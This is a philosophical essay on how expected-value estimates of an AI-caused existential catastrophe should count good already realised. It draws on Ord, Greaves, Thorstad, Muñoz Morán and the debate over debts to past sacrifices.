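# How expected-value estimates of AI catastrophe should count realised value that is later destroyed

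## The question and the terms it needs

Anyone who estimates how bad an AI catastrophe would be has to consider both the future it would prevent and the good that people had already enjoyed when it struck. The second part is easier to overlook, and it raises the question of whether past good keeps its worth once everything else has gone. This question belongs to the theory of value, and philosophers have argued over versions of it for single lives, for projects and for humanity as a whole, mostly without AI in mind.

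Suppose a civilisation builds advanced AI and then has the best century of its history. People live long and healthy lives, poverty ends, and there is more good science and music than in all the centuries before. At the end of the century, the AI kills everyone. Anyone adding up the civilisation's value from the outside must decide how much that century counts. They could count its full value, as they would if another good century had followed, or only part of it, or none, on the view that flourishing that ends this way came to nothing.

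Suppose the century is worth 100 units of value, one for each year, and everything before it is worth 50. If the AI had stayed benign, later ages would have added another 900. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are only illustrative. Killing everyone would be a monstrous wrong whatever value the century is given.

### Catastrophe, expectation and population

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future would have had, by extinction or otherwise. An oppressive regime that permanently controlled the world and kept most people miserable would be one, even though humanity would survive. Greaves (2023) gives this example in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and adds that extinction counts only if it is premature, since humanity will eventually die out regardless.

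Expected value is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. A one-in-four chance of 100 units, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 25. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives the general formula:

EV(E) = Σ Pr(w | E) × V(w)

Here E is an event, such as humanity's surviving the next century, and w is a possible world. Pr(w | E) is the probability of that world given the event, and V(w) is how good the world is. A possible world is, roughly, a complete history of everything, so V(w) includes the past as well as the future. This is easy to miss. In the LessWrong discussion *Existential risk and existential hope definitions*, a commenter writes that expected value is "always about the future". The formula has no such restriction, though there is a good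 reason why the past usually makes no difference to a decision.

Whether people should go by expected value at all is a separate question. A cautious person might prefer a safe prospect to a riskier one with the same expected value, and Mogensen takes that preference seriously.

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. A population axiology extends the ranking to outcomes with different numbers of people at different levels of welfare. For example, it ranks a world of ten billion good lives against a world of one billion slightly better lives. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the average view ranks them by that sum divided by the number of people.

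On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, no child exists to miss out, so on this view the decision has made nothing worse. Greaves remarks that the view's implications for extinction are less obvious than they look, because extinction both kills existing people and prevents others from being born.

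The last basic term is time-separability. A theory is time-separable if the value it assigns to each period doesn't depend on what happens in other periods. For example, if value is simply happiness minus suffering, a happy 1925 adds the same amount whether 1975 is peaceful or disastrous. Ord relies on this property in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where he draws the value of humanity at each moment as the height of a curve and the total value as the area under it. He says this picture fits the total view, as well as a view that adds up the average welfare at each moment over time. He says it excludes a view that averages welfare over everyone who will ever live, because on that view one generation's contribution depends on how well all the others fare.

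### Realised, interim and remaining value

The present and the date of a possible catastrophe divide the value of a history into three parts. Realised value is the good or bad that has occurred by a given time, here the present. Interim value is what will occur between now and the date of the possible catastrophe. Remaining value is what would occur after that date if the catastrophe did not happen.

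In the example, when the civilisation switches on its AI, realised value is 50, interim value is 100 and remaining value is 900. On the last evening of the century, before the AI has attacked, realised value is 150 and almost no interim value is left. The same good century that was counted as interim value is now counted as realised value. So a planner at the start who asks whether the century would be worth having is asking about interim value, while an observer at the end who asks whether it counted is asking about realised value. Much confusion comes from treating these two questions as one.

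The planner's position is the one that matters for decisions. Write R, I and F for the three amounts and p for the probability of the catastrophe. If later destruction takes nothing away from earlier good, and the theory of value is time-separable so that the amounts can simply add up, the expected value of an option is

R + I + (1 − p)F

The planner now has two options. The coming century is worth 100 under a fast roll-out of the AI and 60 under a slow one. For simplicity, the probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent either way. The fast option comes to 50 + 100 + 720 = 870 and the slow one to 50 + 60 + 720 = 830. The gap of 40 would be the same whatever the civilisation's past was worth, because the past is the same under every option. Interim value differs between the two options, and a planner who left it out would value them equally.

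Mogensen's question about human survival incorporates the same point. He compares only worlds that share the actual past, back to the origin of life on Earth, but differ in whether humans go extinct by some future date. He sets aside whether history as a whole has been worth it. Schopenhauer thought it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the Moon. Someone could agree with him and still not know what people should do now, because an Earth that never had life is no longer an option.

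There is a condition on all this, and much of the dispute turns on it. R drops out of the comparison only if the catastrophe leaves R alone. Suppose instead that a catastrophe cancels some share of the good realised by the time it happens, and call this cancelled share λ, a number from 0 to 1. The expected value of an option becomes

(1 − pλ)(R + I) + (1 − p)F

At λ = 0 this is the earlier formula and the good century counts in full, while at λ = 1 the century counts for nothing if a catastrophe follows. For any λ above zero, the formula multiplies R by p, which people can influence. The past can't change, but its worth would now depend on what happens next, so a planner choosing between a riskier and a safer option would have to take that worth into account. The cancelled share is only an accounting device. It doesn't explain why a catastrophe should cancel anything, and some positions in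 the literature fit it badly.

Remaining value is also difficult to assess because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Mogensen adapts an approach from Jeff McMahan's work on the badness of death. In one example, a young person steps off the kerb without looking and a bus kills her. If we imagine the smallest change that keeps her alive that day, she survives with terrible injuries and dies a few weeks later, so her death in the road would seem no great loss. McMahan instead imagines that no part of the accident happened, while keeping her life up to that point the same. Mogensen proposes doing the same for extinction.

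The remedy works less well when the cause of death also shaped the life before it, as a long illness does, and Mogensen finds a possible parallel in climate change. The invented civilisation has the same problem, because the AI system that kills everyone in the hundredth year also made the hundred years good. Nobody can imagine the system away and keep the good it did. The figure of 900 is for a history in which the same AI keeps behaving well. The figure would be different if people noticed the danger in year ninety-nine and shut the system down, losing much of what it gave them. Anyone estimating remaining value therefore has to specify which history they mean. The estimate is also an expectation, since a civilisation that survives one danger may still succumb to a later one.

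### What it can mean to destroy value

The claim that a catastrophe would destroy enormous value can mean at least three different things. A fire in a concert hall illustrates them on a small scale.

The fire has prevented future good, because the hall's coming season of concerts will not take place. This is the loss in Ord's picture, where the curve stops early and the area after that point is missing.

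The hall itself has also gone. It was a fine building with a particular sound, and people who cared about it may regret its loss even if a better hall opens across the street the next morning and no concert is cancelled. In that case the total of future good is no smaller, and may be larger, but something valuable no longer exists. Future good can also be lost without anything being destroyed, as when a strike closes the hall for a year and prevents a season of good music.

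Finally, someone might think that the fire reduces the worth of the concerts given in previous years. The audiences enjoyed them, and no fire can change that. But if the musicians gave those concerts to found a tradition, the earlier evenings may be worth less now that there will be no tradition. This is by far the most contentious of the claims, and the only one on which the destroyed century itself would count for less than 100. Someone can hold that the loss from a catastrophe includes the whole future that would have followed, and every library and language, and still count the century at its full value.

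### Going extinct and being extinct

People who agree that extinction caused by a superintelligent AI would be terrible can disagree about why. The philosopher Émile P. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct afterwards, and sorts views by the weight they give to each. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Further-loss views count those harms too, but also treat the absence of humanity afterwards as a loss.

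Torres has a case that pulls the two apart. A superintelligence persuades everyone that they should not have children, by honest argument and without coercion, and over about 120 years the species fades out. Nobody dies early. An equivalence theorist has nothing to object to here, whereas a further-loss theorist may think it one of the worst things that could happen. The two also part over Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. For the equivalence theorist the last one per cent adds its own deaths and no more. Parfit thought that this last step made by far the greater difference, because with it the whole future goes. (There is a further camp, the pro-extinctionists, who think that a world without people would be an improvement, though most of them condemn any killing to bring it about.)

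In the example, the two views differ mainly over the 900. Equivalence theorists count the years that people alive at the catastrophe would have gone on to enjoy, and ignore the rest because it belongs to people who will never exist. They still count the good century as 100. Further-loss theorists count more of the 900, but they may disagree with one another about the century. Most of the losses they name lie in the future, such as the missing generations or the science that nobody will finish. But Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear war, also feared a further loss to people in the past. He thought extinction would bring a second death on those already dead, after which it would be as though they had never lived. Knowing that someone holds a further-loss view therefore doesn't tell us what value they would enter for the century.

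### Five positions

The simplest position is that realised value counts in full whatever happens later, so a catastrophe removes only future value. On the undermining view, later destruction makes earlier sacrifices, projects or achievements less worthwhile than they would have been. On a shape view, the order of good and bad periods affects the value of a whole life or history, so a good century followed by a bad one may be worth less than the same two centuries in reverse. Conservatism about value holds that there is reason to keep existing valuable things, beyond the amount of value they contribute, even where something better could replace them. On some population axiologies, including the average view, the value of future lives depends partly on the lives people have already lived, so the past still affects the calculation even though nobody can change it.

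## The view that realised value stands and only the future is lost

On the simplest of the five positions, the civilisation's good century is worth 100 units whether or not the AI kills everyone at the end. The loss is the 900 units that would have come afterwards. People who build mathematical models of existential risk tend to take this view without arguing for it, because they are interested in the future and drop the past from their calculations early on.

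### Value as the area under a curve

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the view a clear mathematical form. He writes v(t) for the height of his curve at the moment t, in units of value per year, for instance. If humanity began at time b and will end at time e, the value of its whole history is the area under the curve between those dates:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from b to e

Ord mostly starts the sum at the present, since nobody can change what came before, but the method works just as well from the beginning.

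Ord leaves open what goes into v. For a classical utilitarian, it is the happiness minus the suffering at a given moment. Others could include art, knowledge, achievements or the natural environment, or count inequality between people alive at the same time as bad. But Ord does require value to be at least roughly quantitative, so that it makes sense to add it up, and time-separable, so that the total is a sum of contributions that each have a date.

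Critical-level views, on which an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above some fixed threshold, meet both constraints, as the total view does. So do some person-affecting views. Ord's framework is also compatible with some theories of diminishing value, such as one on which an extra person in 2100 adds less value the more people there are in 2100, because everything relevant happens at one time. It excludes a theory on which that person adds less value the more people have ever lived, because the value of 2100 would then depend on how many people lived before it. The framework also leaves out parts of morality that aren't about value, such as rules that people must never break.

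With the two constraints in place, the cost of a catastrophe follows in a few lines. Let it strike at time T and kill everyone. Without it, the value of history is

∫ v(t) dt from b to T, plus ∫ v(t) dt from T to e

With it, the second term is missing. Subtracting one history from the other leaves

loss = ∫ v(t) dt, from T to e

The loss is the area under the curve after T and includes none of the value already realised. If the later years would have been miserable on balance, that area is negative and losing it is a gain. If the catastrophe leaves survivors in a worse world, the loss is the area between the old curve and the new one. Pain and terror in the final days also count, as a dip in the curve just before T. If the deaths in the example have a value of −5 in themselves, the total loss from the AI's attack is 905 units rather than 900.

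The subtraction only works if the years before T have the same value in both histories. A critic could agree that the same concerts, cures and happy childhoods happened in both and still say that they are worth less in the history that ends badly. Separability rules this out, but Ord assumes it as a condition for using his framework. So the derivation can't persuade anyone who thinks that a bad ending reduces the value of what came before. In terms of the cancelled share, he sets λ to zero from the start. He also leaves aside whether past good must in some sense still exist in order to count.

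Separability is most convincing for pleasure, pain and health, and less so for achievements. Surveyors might spend forty years mapping a coast, only for their office to burn down the week before they print the map. A defender of the view can say that a map's value arises when people use it, so the fire prevented future value, and whatever interest and companionship the surveyors had during those forty years still counts. Much apparent damage to the past can be redescribed as a loss of future value, though it is harder to believe that all of it can.

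The same reasoning applies to past suffering. If people had suffered for centuries before the AI, that suffering would count in full no matter how good later centuries were.

When Ord compares existential risk with other ways of changing the future, such as advancing progress, he also simplifies by treating the danger as occurring now and setting the value of everything after the catastrophe at zero. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent then multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25 per cent. He considers the simplification fairly accurate as long as the dangerous period is less than one per cent of humanity's future. In the example it is ten per cent, because the good century is the first of ten. If the catastrophe came immediately, one percentage point of risk would change expected value by 10 units, a hundredth of 1,000. Because it comes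 after the good century, the change is 9 units.

### A large fraction of what?

Suppose a civilisation has realised 90 units of value and has 10 still to come. If it goes extinct today, it loses those 10 units, which are all of its future value but only a tenth of the total it would have realised over its whole history. Whether the extinction counts as an existential catastrophe depends on which proportion matters.

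On one definition that Greaves considers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of what humanity's future would have been worth. She measures the value of that future by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. She specifies "immediately" so that the whole future is lost, and "painlessly" so that the horror of dying isn't counted. She includes effects on animals but excludes anything that would happen regardless of humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

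This value is a difference between two histories, so Greaves needs no zero point for histories as a whole. Temperature works the same way. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and remains so in Fahrenheit, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero of the Celsius scale is only a convention. In the example, history is worth 100 if all goes well and 90 if humanity dies out tonight. If it is worth, say, 92 when a dictatorship takes over for good, the takeover destroys 8 of the 10 units at stake, or 80 per cent. Moving the zero so that every history gains 1,000 makes the figures 1,100, 1,090 and 1,092, and the takeover still destroys 80 per cent of the future's value. But the loss as a share of the whole history's value falls from 8 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, even though only the zero has changed.

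In 2015, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt defined an existential catastrophe as the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". Greaves says that this definition needs the words "of the future of humanity" added. Read literally, it would count the alien pleasures and the past, since the value of a possible world includes both. A civilisation that had realised 90 units of value and expected 10 more could then never suffer an existential catastrophe, because it would have too little left to lose. If its past had been worth −5 instead, its whole history would be worth 5, and extinction would destroy 10 units, or 200 per cent of that total.

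The choice of fraction determines what people call the event, but the loss is 10 units either way, and an expected-value estimate requires only the size of the loss.

Since nobody knows what the future holds, Greaves also gives definitions in terms of expected value. Write E(V) for the expected value of history as things stand, E(V | C) for its expected value supposing that the event C occurs, and E(V | X) for its expected value supposing that humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

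E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

where α is whatever share counts as large. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Past value appears in all four terms and cancels on each side.

If "supposing that C occurs" means learning that C occurs, an event can count as a catastrophe merely because it reveals earlier damage. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that AI technology has made permanent, though only the inner circle knows it. When everyone else finds out, their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the damage was done when the dictators took over. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what would follow if the discovery were to happen, holding fixed whatever the discovery doesn't cause. By that test, the takeover counts as the catastrophe and the discovery doesn't.

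The date of assessment also matters. In another of her cases, a sadist creates and tortures a vast number of people this century, more than would ever live after 2200. After 2200, life returns to normal. Someone who counts from the 2020s onwards finds that a large part of the future's value is permanently lost, while someone who counts from 2200 finds no loss. By then the suffering is realised disvalue, which is just as bad as before but no longer part of the future.

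### A model with the same risk in every century

Ord's curve describes a single history, but a planner who doesn't know how long humanity will last needs an average over many possible histories. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model of this kind, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century has the same value v. Humanity has the same probability r of going extinct in every century it reaches. After extinction there is no more value.

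The chance of getting through the first i centuries is (1 − r) multiplied by itself i times. Thorstad gives a century its value only if humanity gets through it, so the expected value of the world is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

We could instead count a century in full even when it ends in extinction. The present century is then certain to count, the next one counts if humanity survives this one, and so on:

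v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the world is worth 4v on the first convention and 5v on the second. At 0.1 per cent, the figures are 999v and 1,000v. The gap is always one v because humanity is certain to die out eventually in this model, and the conventions differ only in whether they count the century when that happens. Both count every earlier century in full, so a history that ends in its fourth century is worth 3v on the first convention and 4v on the second.

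The first convention fits a catastrophe at the start of the century and the second fits one at the end, so neither assumes that later destruction undoes earlier good. If catastrophes are as likely to come early as late, the natural figure at 20 per cent is about 4.5v.

This matters for the example, where the AI attacks at the end of a good century. A modeller who used centuries as the unit and followed the first convention would count those hundred years as zero. That zero would result from the length of the unit, not from a philosophical judgement about the years. If the unit is a year instead, a 20 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.223 per cent a year. Humanity can then expect about 447.6 complete years, or 448.6 if the last one counts too, so the conventions differ by one year rather than a hundred.

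Now suppose that people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and can do nothing about later risks. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. On the first convention, getting through it secures this century's v and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. On the second, this century's v is safe in any case, and getting through it secures a future worth v/r, because the next century is then certain to count. So on both conventions the gain is

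fr × v/r = fv

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value. The conventions would also agree if the risk varied from century to century, because their totals would still differ by exactly v.

The two conventions give different results when centuries differ in value. Reducing the risk tends to postpone extinction, so a different century becomes the last. If all centuries are worth the same, it makes no difference which of them a modeller leaves out. But suppose value grows steadily, so that the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. If r is 20 per cent and f is a tenth, the reduction is worth fv/r, or 0.5v, under Thorstad's convention. If the last century counts in full, the reduction is worth fv(1 + r)/r, or 0.6v, because the postponed catastrophe comes in a more valuable century.

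The difference can also go the other way. Suppose the present century is worth 3v and every later one is worth v. The same reduction is then worth 0.14v if the final century counts for nothing and 0.10v if it counts in full. A modeller who expects the present century to be unusually good or bad therefore has to specify when in the century the catastrophe would happen.

### Why a high risk can make reducing it less valuable

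The quantity fv doesn't contain r, so halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2 per cent. Halving the larger risk removes more danger, but that risk comes back every century, so the future that people save is correspondingly shorter. In this model the two effects cancel out.

Thorstad concludes from this that, in the simple model, reducing existential risk is worth far less than many people concerned about it believe. They often hold that the risk this century is very high, say 20 per cent, and also that reducing it has astronomical value. In the model, eliminating this century's risk altogether is worth one v, the value of a single extra century. Reducing it by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of that, and lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

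His results get worse for the pessimist in several variations. If people can remove a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed proportion, removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2 per cent and only 0.005v when it is 20 per cent. If value grows with the square of time, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 49,950v at 0.2 per cent and 4.5v at 20 per cent. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of v at 20 per cent.

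How we count value realised before a catastrophe also matters more when the risk is higher. If the risk is 20 per cent a century and humanity's final century counts in full, the present century accounts for a fifth of all the value that humanity can expect from now on. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, it accounts for a thousandth. Leaving out interim value therefore makes little difference to an optimist's estimate but removes a substantial part of a pessimist's.

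The usual reply to Thorstad is that the danger won't last. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, thought that a civilisation passes through a time of perils after it acquires the power to destroy itself, and becomes much safer if it gets through. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, puts this into the model. The risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level s for good. Let S be the expected value of a future in which the risk is already down to s, which is v(1 − s)/s. Then cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

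fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first term can never be more than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth, and it can be very large. With a risk of 20 per cent during the perils, a cut of one-tenth is worth the following:

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
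| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(At one point the paper's prose attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but the formula gives 16.)

So the reply can succeed, but only if the period of peril is short and the safety afterwards is very great. The paper compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend with a person who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be wiser to make their remaining days good ones. This advice makes sense only if the days before a death still have value, which is the view of realised value that the model assumes.

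Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short and the period after it very safe. Some people hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they rarely explain how it would do so fast enough or why that would reduce the risk by so much. For example, a world that acted as one would care about more people than any single nation does, but several nations already contain at least 5 per cent of humanity, so the number of people they care about would rise at most twentyfold. Others hope that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the economic model behind this hope treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars would escape a superintelligent machine that had taken control of the Earth.

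These are reasons to doubt particular arguments, but they don't show that the risk will stay high. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the remaining dangers. A reader who takes that possibility seriously should treat his result as conditional.

### Relaxing the assumptions

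The research organisation Rethink Priorities published a more flexible version of the model in Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. Of the six assumptions he lists behind the earlier work, Muñoz Morán keeps two, that there is no value after extinction and that risk is reduced by a fraction. He relaxes the other four: constant value, constant risk, an effect confined to this century, and centuries as the shortest unit of time. In his version, each year that humanity survives adds its value to the total already accrued, and a catastrophe stops the total from growing but does not reduce it.

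One worked example starts with a risk of one in five over the coming century, spread evenly across the years. After that the risk drops to 0.01 per cent a year, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. The world can then expect about 5,117 years' worth of value. Halving the risk for the next five years, and only those five, raises this to about 5,145. The intervention is worth roughly 28.6 years of a world like ours. (Readers who check the algebra should know that he once gives the answer for the simple model as v/r, where his own sum and his later table have v(1 − r)/r. The slip is exactly the difference between the two conventions.)

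Muñoz Morán also varies how long the benefit lasts, how value grows, and whether further dangerous periods follow the first. Growth has by far the largest effect. In a time-of-perils scenario with constant value, cutting the risk by one ten-thousandth for a single year is worth less than 0.002 years. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread out through space, the same cut is worth about 10,900 years. Adding a second dangerous period reduces the cut's value by less than a fifth. He suspects that few interventions reduce risk for more than 50 years, partly because politics and technology change and partly because someone else would probably have done the same thing later.

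A reader's comment on the report, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, makes a good objection. In the time-of-perils scenario, the yearly risk never falls below one in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of surviving another million years is about 1 in 10^43. According to the comment, this amounts to assuming that a long-lived technological civilisation is impossible.

The objection also applies to Thorstad's figures, because a planner is unlikely to know the later risk exactly. Suppose she sees a 99 per cent chance that it will be 0.1 per cent a century and a 1 per cent chance that it will be one in a million. The second possibility makes up most of the expected value, because it allows much longer futures. With two perilous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 176v instead of 16v. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on being nearly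 certain that humanity can't become very safe, which is a stronger claim than doubting the arguments that it will.

### Two accounting errors

Someone can accept all of this and still enter the realised value wrongly when estimating the cost of an AI catastrophe.

One mistake is to score every history that ends in catastrophe as zero, however long and good it was. It's an easy slip, since the models do set the value of everything after extinction at zero, and "nothing more" quickly turns into "nothing". In the example of the fast roll-out, realised value was 50, interim value 100 and remaining value 900, with a 20 per cent risk. The correct expected value is

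50 + 100 + 0.8 × 900 = 870

Scoring the doomed history as zero gives

0.8 × (50 + 100 + 900) = 840

The missing 30 is a fifth of the 150 units that the civilisation enjoys whether or not the AI kills everyone. The earlier formula also gives the second sum when λ is 1. Anyone who calculates this way has assumed that a catastrophe cancels all the good that came before it, perhaps without realising that this is debatable.

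Suppose astronomers learn that an asteroid will certainly wipe out humanity in 80 years. If every history that ends in extinction scores zero, nobody has any reason to cure a disease in the meantime, because the total will be zero either way. Humanity will go extinct eventually even without an asteroid, so the rule, if applied strictly, would score every possible history at zero.

An analyst can safely measure value from the present and give extinction today a value of zero, because adding the same number to every outcome's value never changes which option is better. Extinction after a hundred good years must then have a value of 100, counting each good year as 1, so it is an error to give both outcomes zero.

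The other mistake is to count the realised value as a further loss, adding the 150 to the 900 and reporting a loss of 1,050. The loss is 900, because the history is worth 1,050 without the catastrophe and 150 with it. A loss of 1,050 would leave a total of zero, which is the previous mistake again. People tend to add the two figures because it is natural to say that if the AI kills us, we lose the whole future and everything we have achieved as well.

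The result is worse if the analyst already counts value only from the last evening of the century. Extinction that night then scores zero, and subtracting the 150 makes it −150. If the century had been twice as good, the same calculation would give −250, so the more good the civilisation did before it died, the lower the score would be.

This probably comes from confusing things with their benefits. The catastrophe does destroy the civilisation's hospitals, libraries and skills, or leave nobody to use them, but their usefulness to later generations is already part of the 900. An accountant who values a factory by its future profits counts those profits only once when the factory burns down, and doesn't count the profits its owners spent years ago. Someone might think that a great library also matters apart from anything its readers would get from it. That would justify a further entry for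 the loss of the library, but no reason to set the amount equal to the value of the century that built it.

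## The view that destruction makes past sacrifices and projects less worthwhile

Some of the good in a civilisation's history exists because earlier people gave something up for it. Suppose that, long before the AI, one generation in the example spent its best years draining malarial marshes. Many of the workers died of malaria, but their descendants lived on the land in good health through the good century. If realised value stands, the workers' suffering and their descendants' health both count in full, and the AI's attack changes neither. Yet many people would feel that the attack also affects the workers, because they laboured for later generations and there will be no more of them after the attack.

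It is hard to tell whether this feeling is about the value of the workers' lives, a debt that later people owe them, or just the future they hoped for. Only the first would give an analyst a reason to count the past as less valuable.

### A debt to people who made sacrifices

Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that ending humanity would wrong the dead, even if everyone alive agreed to it, because many of our forebears gave up their lives or livelihoods for the good of posterity. Without this argument, anyone who thinks that an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody would have trouble objecting, because the living would have consented and people who were never born couldn't complain.

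Kaczmarek and Beard support this with a case called Liver Transplant, which they repeat in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* when replying to a critic. Jeff is dying, and a stranger named Michael gives him part of his liver, though Michael has no duty to and it will shorten his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would think that Jeff had reason to take better care of Michael's gift, and that he wronged Michael by wasting it.

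The argument then generalises to anyone who goes beyond her duty, at great cost to herself, because she reasonably judges that this will enable others to achieve a greater good. Her sacrifice gives those others a reason to promote the good she made possible, and they wrong her if they fail to. People in the past made many such sacrifices for later generations. If humanity goes extinct, less good will come of those sacrifices than could have, so they will be less morally worthwhile. People who cause extinction therefore wrong the people who made those sacrifices.

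Kaczmarek and Beard don't think this makes anything worse for the past people. If Michael never hears what became of his liver, Jeff has still wronged him, but Michael's life is just as long and happy as it would have been if Jeff had stayed sober. The same is true of the marsh workers. An analyst who used this argument to reduce the value of their lives would be adding a claim that Kaczmarek and Beard reject.

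### Two criticisms and a reply

Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. The marsh workers may have wanted to rid their country of malaria. If that was the whole benefit, their descendants had realised it long before the AI attacked, and extinction did not waste the workers' sacrifice. But if every later healthy life is part of the benefit, the benefits of a sacrifice are never fully realised as long as more people could be born.

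Finneron-Burns also doubts that wasting a sacrifice betrays anyone's trust, since trust requires a prior agreement and we have none with the dead. If someone gives the neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will set up a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they have betrayed no trust.

Kaczmarek and Beard think that it does, but that the neighbours may have a good enough excuse. Putting the money towards college would mean giving up something they badly want, and a gift can oblige its recipients to give up only so much. By "trust", Kaczmarek and Beard mean an expectation that people will respond to moral reasons, though they accept that it may not be the best word. This kind of trust doesn't require people to have agreed to anything or to follow the giver's wishes.

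As for the ambiguity, they deny that there has to be a line between sacrifices that were worthwhile and sacrifices that weren't. Worthwhileness comes in degrees, and it is always better for a sacrifice to have more of it, however much it already has. Whether we must act on that reason depends on how much difference we would make, what it would cost us, and how far the burden is one we would be disposed to take on anyway. Nobody can owe a larger sacrifice than the one the benefactor made. (They also suspect that their principle is too narrow. It doesn't cover someone who gives up more than anybody could gain from it, though it seems wrong to waste that person's gift too.)

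This answers the demand for a cut-off well, but it makes the claim about extinction weaker than it first sounded. Suppose the marsh workers gave up 5 units of value. By the last evening of the century, their sacrifice has given later people 25 units, and without an AI attack it would give another 80 afterwards. The net return is 20 if the AI attacks and 100 if it doesn't. An attack would make the sacrifice much less worthwhile than it could have been, but no less worthwhile than it was that evening, and it would still have been well worth making. The lost 80 units are already part of the 900 units of remaining value, so an analyst shouldn't count them again as a wasted sacrifice.

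Finneron-Burns's other criticism is that Kaczmarek and Beard assume without support that bringing people into existence can benefit them. In Liver Transplant the gift helps Jeff, who already exists, whereas extinction mostly prevents people from coming into existence. Many of the people Kaczmarek and Beard hope to persuade would deny that coming into existence can be a benefit.

They admit the assumption but call it modest. They assume that a good life is good for the person who lives it, but not that anyone has a duty to create such lives, which is what their opponents mainly reject. On their account, we should bring about a good future for the sake of the past people who made sacrifices for it. They also point out that most of us think creating a miserable life harms the person who lives it, so it would be odd to deny that creating a good life can benefit the person who lives it. And we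 are grateful to people who helped prevent a nuclear exchange in the Cold War. That gratitude doesn't seem misplaced, even though many of us would never have been born after such a war and so can't say that these people made us better off than we would have been.

Another explanation of the gratitude could be that the absence of war was good without being good for anyone in particular. Kaczmarek and Beard mention this explanation but don't find it appealing, though they concede that others might. The dispute matters less for a violent catastrophe than for a gradual, voluntary extinction, because an AI that killed everyone would kill people already living on the drained land, who would otherwise have gone on benefiting from the workers' sacrifice.

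Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, finds Finneron-Burns's critique convincing and adds an objection. He groups Kaczmarek and Beard with philosophers who think that humanity's survival has some value in addition to the welfare of future people. In his example, every life in an endless future is at first barely not worth living, and the lives are then improved one at a time until all of them are barely worth living. At some point the good lives almost make up for the bad ones. If making past sacrifices worthwhile has any value of its own, that value could outweigh the remaining shortfall, making a future that was bad overall for the people in it better than extinction. Fanciullo thinks that these philosophers can avoid this conclusion only by placing arbitrary restrictions on when the additional value counts.

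Kaczmarek and Beard could reply that a sacrifice becomes more worthwhile through the good that comes of it, so a future that does its inhabitants more harm than good would not make past sacrifices more worthwhile. But then the worthwhileness of those sacrifices would simply rise and fall with the welfare of future people. We could still use it to identify whom we wrong by allowing the future to be destroyed, but it is hard to see what it would add to a total that already includes that welfare.

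### Projects that end too soon

The marsh workers finished their project, but many people work on projects that will take several more generations, and extinction would leave these incomplete. In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", since it had been an exciting story and some of humanity's long-term endeavours weren't yet complete. He didn't think the happiness of possible people gives anyone a reason to create them, so he couldn't appeal to the happiness that extinction would prevent. In the end he treated his attitude as a personal preference.

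Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, looks for a reason that other people could share. Knutzen is sceptical of debts to the past, so this view differs from Kaczmarek and Beard's principle, which they call the Unfinished Business Account. On Knutzen's view, humanity's business is unfinished when people have begun a project with a goal that would be valuable to reach, and they can still make progress towards it. Science is the main example, because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Art probably isn't one, because although it would be good for people to go on painting, painters aren't collectively working to complete it.

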